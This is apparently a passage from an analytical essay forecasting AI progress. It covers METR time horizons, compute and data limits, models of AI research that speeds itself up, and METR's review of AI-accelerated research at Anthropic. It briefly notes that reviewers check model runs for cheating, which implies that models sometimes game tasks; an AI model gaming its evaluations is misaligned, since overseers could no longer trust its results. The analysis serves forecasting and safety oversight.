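2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. Each AI model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
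4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side equals zero. Take a hypothetical model with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. At 80% success the left-hand side is 1.39, and the horizon falls to 13 minutes. The choice of reliability therefore matters a great deal.

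The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

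The measurements below come from Kwa and colleagues, METR's website, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

| Published | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
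| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models, on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

The last two rows are not really comparable, though they look like a slowdown. The 12-hour figure had a wide 95% range, 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set took people eight hours or longer. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November figure comes from a new set with much longer tasks.

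Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is tenfold a year. The pace has risen steadily. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the threshold is a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models reach the threshold in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. A forty-year career of 80,000 hours takes 11.5 doublings.

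| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 9.5 months | 18 months | 32 months |
| Working year | 22 months | 43 months | 75 months |
| Forty-year career | 42 months | 81 months | 138 months |

The dates in this table run from 2027 to 2038. The middle column uses a doubling time of seven months, the long-run figure that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, so it requires only a return to that earlier pace. After METR's January 2026 update, the essay *METR Time Horizons* argued that this slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and the essay argued that they would have less room to do so once it took up a sizable share of compute. The slowdown had not happened by November. AI help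 with research may also be keeping the pace up, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded for one company.

Errors in the present level matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. That is 1.2 doublings, so it would move every date in the first column by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, those tasks look too short, and the true trend is even faster.

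Equal increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability, however. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, was probably less impressive than it looked. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so the same problem doesn't apply to the more recent trend. It is unknown whether the line stays straight for tasks that take a month or a year.

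Cotra's forecast is a useful test of the method. In January 2026 she extended the trend, allowed for some acceleration, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. The 27 hours METR reported in November was close to her original median, although the tasks had changed in between. This suggests that a single surprising measurement near the top of a test's range is a poor reason to abandon a trend.

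### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measure covers a narrow range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method needs only some overlap between tests, so it can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if no single benchmark suits both. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting GPT-5 at 150.

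According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. This second measure, based on mostly different tests, also shows that progress sped up.

The index does not help in choosing a threshold, because nobody knows what a model with a given future score could do, such as the 194 or so that the index will reach in September 2028 at 14 points a year. The index rises linearly while time horizons rise exponentially, but the two trends are compatible, since each doubling of the time horizon could correspond to a fixed number of points. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. If so, "exponential" describes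 growth in METR's unit, hours of human work, and may not describe growth in intelligence. This objection does not affect forecasts about hours of work, but it weakens forecasts of superintelligence based on the same trend.

### What horizon would superintelligence have?

A model with a one-year horizon would succeed half the time at well-defined software projects that take a skilled person a year. Such a model would be enormously valuable, but it might not be a superintelligence, which would have to do the work better than a person.

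An exponential trend may also be too slow. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is part of why the AI Futures Project allows for horizons that grow faster than exponentially.

Thresholds measured in hours fit mathematics poorly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had failed to find, came in the same month that METR put the time horizon for its new tasks at about a day. At the other extreme, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. If both keep improving at the present rate, operating a computer by sight will lag software by 19 to 24 months. METR found similar exponential trends across the domains it compared, which supports the view that progress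 in the weaker areas is delayed rather than stalled.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks because they involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened last month. METR compares the times people take on its tasks to those of a new hire or a freelancer, not an employee who knows the project. It also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

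Reinforcement learning may widen this gap, since it works best when a computer can check the answer. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap does not seem to come from a fixed limit on their ability.

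*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger criticism using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observes on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant ratio of that size would delay the forecast dates by only about a year and a half. But he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and dates extrapolated from METR's trend will be much too early for real research.

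His exact ratios are uncertain because he estimates the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR's measurements, five months is a short period, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The direction is much better supported, since METR's own comparisons and Hong's test of real work show the same one.

### Chips, power, data and money

A trend can also end because its inputs run short. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Companies can keep training compute growing faster than chip supply for a limited time, by using a larger share of their chips for one training run or by running it for longer.

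Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Extending a run beyond about nine months makes no economic sense, and the largest runs should reach that length around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless companies add chips faster to compensate.

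A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have to start now on most of the capacity they will use in 2028. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, a 2.5-fold increase in about 14 months. Training compute would grow more than sixfold in that time if its present trend continued.

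In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI worked out how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^31 |

Power was the tightest constraint, but even it allows a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. If training runs grow 5-fold a year from Grok 4, they would reach the power limit in 2029. These central estimates have very wide ranges, but they suggest that physical limits leave room for a few more years of growth at the current rate, not decades. Epoch AI still considers the trends likely to last through 2030.

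Data may run short earlier if companies rely on human-written text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The usual reply is that models can now learn from text written by other models and from practice on problems with checkable answers. This is convincing for programming and mathematics, but less so for work in which nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

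Money could be the first thing to limit the growth of training runs. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so if the largest run cost $1 billion now, the largest would cost $43 billion in three years and $525 billion in five. Investors will pay for that only if revenue grows roughly as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. In their model, a horizon depends on effective compute, which grows both when companies train with more compute and when they use more compute for experiments that improve algorithms. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the model's other assumptions, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would double the doubling time for horizons. A one-year horizon, 22 months away at today's pace, would then be 45 months away.

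They checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes that use the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, with some levelling off at the top. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they then estimated that models would be able to complete one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates now look late because the calculation starts from the old seven-month doubling time, but the four-year difference shows how sensitive the forecast is to compute.

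Companies can get more out of the chips they have. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so other improvements account for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments need compute and that adding researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for a shortage of it. If AI systems doing research could instead find better algorithms without many more chips, software progress might continue, or even speed up, while hardware growth slowed.

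## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Forecasts with the shortest timelines to superintelligence assume that a feedback loop will speed up AI progress beyond today's trends. AI improves AI software, the better software lets the same chips do more research, and that research improves the next version sooner. If the loop keeps accelerating progress without new hardware, forecasters call the result a software intelligence explosion. Without a loop like this, it would be hard to explain why superintelligence would arrive within months of the first automated AI researchers.

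### From Good to Davidson

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that the machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good gave no equations, and he didn't consider whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

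Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, worked out a timetable for AI research that speeds itself up in 1985, as the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computers double in speed over two years, and AI then takes over designing faster ones. The AI designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite after four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but in the chip industry each doubling has taken more work than the last.

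In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson simulated AI progress while allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In his simulation, AI gradually takes over cognitive tasks as effective compute grows, and this automation speeds up research on both chips and software. His median estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

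### The equation

Most of these models have the same core. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do on a given stock of chips. Then

growth rate of A = c × (research effort) / A^(1/r)

where c is a constant. This is Jones's equation for the growth of technology, with 1 − φ rewritten as 1/r. The number r is the returns to research: each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. A low r means that ideas quickly get harder to find.

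Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware never changes. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, which gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress accelerates. At r = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes 4 months, all the later ones together take about 27 more, so A becomes infinite after about 31 months. At r = 0.8 the exponent is −0.25, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last and progress slows.

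| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 98 months | 55 years |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 23 months | 29 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | 14 months |

Even with r below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every eight months with human researchers, and that automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. The first doubling then takes about 24 days. At r = 0.8, the old pace returns after about 13 doublings, a 10,000-fold gain. That gain takes just over three years, compared with almost nine at a steady eight months per doubling.

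A tenfold jump may be modest. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Davidson, argues that soon after full automation, a company could run AI researchers that outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude.

However, the equation sets no upper limit on A. It assumes that researchers never wait for an experiment to finish or a new model to train, and that doubling their number always doubles the speed of progress. The fixed-hardware version also assumes that AI does every part of the research. Because A measures the quantity of research, not its quality, Ord thinks "labour explosion" is a more accurate name for what these models describe. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

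### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over roughly the same period. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year and research staff at AI companies 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92 to 0.86, so r is 1.07.

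Others have used the same idea in different fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision. Eth and Davidson drew on several areas of computer science. Tadepalli collects the results:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
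| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Even a difference as small as that between r = 0.8 and r = 1.25 leads to very different futures.

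Efficiency growth is the hardest part to measure. Tadepalli combines four estimates. Three, based on the price of running models and the compute needed to train language and vision models, lie between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that help at any scale. These added only about 9% a year, which would put r near 0.1. This fourth estimate is probably too pessimistic, since researchers may still find large gains at today's scale. But it can't be dismissed, because a software explosion by definition happens on fixed hardware.

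### Experiments need computing power

Most of these estimates also count only people as research effort, although AI companies were rapidly buying more chips during the same years and using some of them for experiments. The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that, if those chips account for much of the past progress, adding AI researchers without adding chips will achieve much less than the estimates of r suggest.

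In a simple model, research effort is labour^(1−s) × experiment compute^s, where s is the weight of experiments. On fixed hardware, only labour grows with A, so effort grows as A^(1−s), and progress accelerates only if r is above 1/(1−s). With equal weights, r has to be above 2, which is higher than any central value in the table. If labour and experiments are also poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing to research effort.

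Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling A lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs grow with A and the threshold goes back to 1. AI researchers might also get more from their experiments by choosing them better, making fewer mistakes and stopping failing ones early.

Better algorithms can make up for limited computing power if small experiments are good enough. A test that once needed a thousand chips may need a hundred after a few years of algorithmic progress. But if an idea has to be tested at nearly the scale of the largest models, companies may use more efficient algorithms to build more ambitious models, and the number of useful experiments will hardly rise.

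Past data haven't settled how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this using figures from four AI companies. Labour looked like a good substitute when they ignored the growing size of frontier models but a very poor one when they allowed for it, and both versions of the analysis fitted the data about equally well. The answer depends on how large an experiment has to be, which a company could test directly by checking how often results from small models hold for large ones.

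Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. A figure near 0 or 100% would be hard to defend, given the estimates of r and the doubt about experiments.

### Dividing the work

Even with plenty of chips, a million AI researchers might hinder one another, for example by duplicating work. Modelers usually account for this by assuming that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by a fixed factor below two. Estimates of r based on past growth already include this ordinary duplication. But with a fixed factor, enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast.

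Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Similarly, more chips let an AI company run more experiments at once, but each experiment contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones.

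Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools that let researchers divide up work and put the results back together. The scarcer of the two, researchers or tools, limits effective research effort. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, an r above 1 still leads to an explosion. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but growth will not keep accelerating.

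AI systems should be easier to organise than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their code and results. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

Hardly anyone has measured how much crowding matters. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the effect of crowding from the difficulty of finding new ideas later on. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks the timing can't be predicted from r alone.

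### Retraining and the length of the loop

Companies take months to train a new model, so improvements arrive in steps, which a smooth equation doesn't show. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He proves that A can become infinite by some finite date only if two conditions hold:

- Generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period.
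- A grows without limit over those generations.

If generation times stay long, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements are. For example, if every generation takes at least a month, a year contains at most 12 of them, and 12 finite improvements give a finite result. Growth in Ord's model usually outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, whereas in the smooth equation any growth that keeps outpacing an exponential by a power of A does reach it.

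Forethought argues that better algorithms could keep shortening training runs. This is possible, but an algorithm that needs a quarter of the compute lets companies train either the same model in a quarter of the time or a better model in the same time. If they always choose the better model, each generation will take as long as the last.

Suppose a company's first training run takes 90 days and each later run takes 20% less time than the one before. Infinitely many runs would then fit into 450 days. But if no run can take less than 10 days, the company completes ten runs in about 400 days and after that about 36 a year. Ord finds a pattern like this quite plausible, with progress first accelerating as machines replace slow human work, then settling into a much faster exponential, and finally levelling off as the technology approaches its limits.

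This has a limited effect on forecast dates, because a company that improves its models 36 times a year could reach superintelligence very quickly even if its progress stayed far from infinite. Ord himself points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's progress.

His work weakens the common inference that an r above 1 in recent data means an explosion is coming. Such data is only limited evidence, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on r and the generation time at every later stage. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop is getting shorter.

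### When people still do some of the research

Tadepalli models the stage when AI does part of AI research but not yet all of it, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Many models combine the two into one number, which implies that more efficiency can make up for less capability, as if enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field.

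Tadepalli treats the tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. As AI takes over tasks, people move to those that remain. If AI does a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited computing power can multiply the research of the human staff by at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is that elasticity.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
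| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

Tadepalli takes the value 0.61 from the GATE growth model. If research tasks are much harder to substitute than this value implies, the ceilings are far lower.

A software explosion needs progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but research is still held up by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the effective number of AI researchers doesn't grow. Tadepalli works out a ratio like r for each kind of progress, and both ratios have to be above 1 for an explosion.

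The ratio for efficiency is the 1.07 calculated earlier. To estimate the ratio for capability, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizons, which he takes to double every 131 days, and attributes 46% of their growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

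He ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs:

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1, so an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on his choice of ranges. The model also leaves out experiment compute entirely, which probably makes an explosion look too likely. It treats AI that surpasses the best humans at choosing research directions as merely more efficient at that task, which may make an explosion look too unlikely.

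Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of runs. METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would strengthen this finding by raising the capability ratio further. But the capability estimate is uncertain, because METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and nobody knows whether AI companies' research contains the same mix of short and long tasks. Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, so it can't describe what happens after AI has automated every task.

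### Loops through chips and the wider economy

Besides speeding up software research, AI could sustain the acceleration by designing better chips and generating profits that pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two kinds of feedback together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

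A much simpler model shows how the loops combine. It assumes that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that each field gets a fixed share of the effort. If the returns are r₁ for software and r₂ for chips, then cumulative research S raises software efficiency as S^r₁ and chip performance as S^r₂. The supply of AI research grows with the product of the two, or S^(r₁+r₂), so progress accelerates whenever r₁ + r₂ is above 1. With software returns of 0.8 alone, progress would slow, but chip returns of only 0.3 would bring the sum to 1.1 and make it accelerate.

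Past returns in chips were much higher than that. The Moore's law figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of nearly 5, since chip power doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers. Forethought therefore gives the hardware loops better odds: about 65% that better chip technology alone could sustain acceleration, and about 80% for producing more chips.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Because the 5% figure is so low, such growth might not require AI to run laboratories and factories on its own.

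The six-year estimate is much less certain than the finding that the loops reinforce one another. The hardware loops have strong returns but are slow. A company can redesign the software around a model in seconds and its training in months, but developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

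## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Models of the feedback loop start from an estimate of how much AI already helps the people who build it, and measurements of this vary widely. In a randomized trial in early 2025, AI slowed programmers down. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

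### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Claude for free.

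The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
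| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one.

METR gives two possible explanations for why the combined data produce a lower figure, 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the combined data misleading. METR's time horizons, which also cover several developers, fit the lower figure better. They now double only about 1.2 times as fast as in 2025, although the tasks have changed.

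A single jump can also make a trend look steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the scores of released models alone could reflect one large step at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to believe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, posts on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and still found that scores rose 1.63 times as fast after it as before. So a jump may explain part of the 1.9, but probably not all of it.

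METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and that one of them called it the biggest factor.

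AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested, and attributed it to reasoning models. The timing of a speed-up is therefore weak evidence of its cause, and METR's 80% figure needs other evidence to support it.

### What Anthropic redacted

Most of the evidence behind METR's assessment is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that METR's reasons for crediting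 AI with most of the speed-up are also missing.

Outsiders can therefore argue about the 1.9 figure, as dprkay did, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR saw the evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions are no reason to think those conclusions are false. But the redactions make mistakes harder to catch, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public version describes one researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

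Other facts also bear on METR's independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

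If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates this speedup in three steps.

1. Algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. If training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms contributed two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra extends the range down to 2 because the doubling itself is uncertain, and so is AI's part in it.
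2. Researchers then need an uplift of 4 to 9 times, where uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's work. Cotra combines labour and experiments in a Cobb-Douglas rule with equal weights, so research speed grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the speed takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.
3. The uplift today may be about 10 times. Cotra assumes that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

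The third step is the least precise, but an example shows that its size is reasonable. Suppose that research effort normally has to grow 2.5-fold a year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. To double that rate, effort has to start at twice its normal level and grow 2.5-fold every six months. After six months, it has to be 3.2 times the level it would otherwise have reached. Experiment compute is no higher than it would have been, so labour has to be 3.2 squared, or about 10, times its usual level for that date. After a full year, labour has to be 25 times its usual level.

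The answer depends heavily on the second step. Giving labour a weight of two thirds instead of a half lowers the range from 4–9 to about 3–5, while a weight of one third raises it to 8–27. With equal weights but an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could triple the speed of research, so either METR's finding or its explanation would have to be wrong.

The result also depends on which of METR's figures one starts from. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, the first two steps give an uplift of about 3.

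An uplift of 10 is more than ten extra colleagues would provide, because people in large teams get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to having ten days to work for every day that passes for everyone else. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from unreleased models, which fits the calculation well but gives it only limited support, because different assumptions could have produced anything from 3 to 27, and people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

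Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more limited conclusion from the fact that progress sped up even though compute growth did not. This counts against the view that a shortage of experiments would already have cancelled out any gain in labour, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. This seems right, since one year of faster progress can't show whether each improvement will make the next one easier or harder to achieve.

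### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven research that can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not seem close to that. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company has to "observe or expect" this doubling, and that automation has to be a plausible cause of much of it.

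In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

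METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. The central estimate was 1.97, with an error of several tenths, so the true value could be above or below 2.

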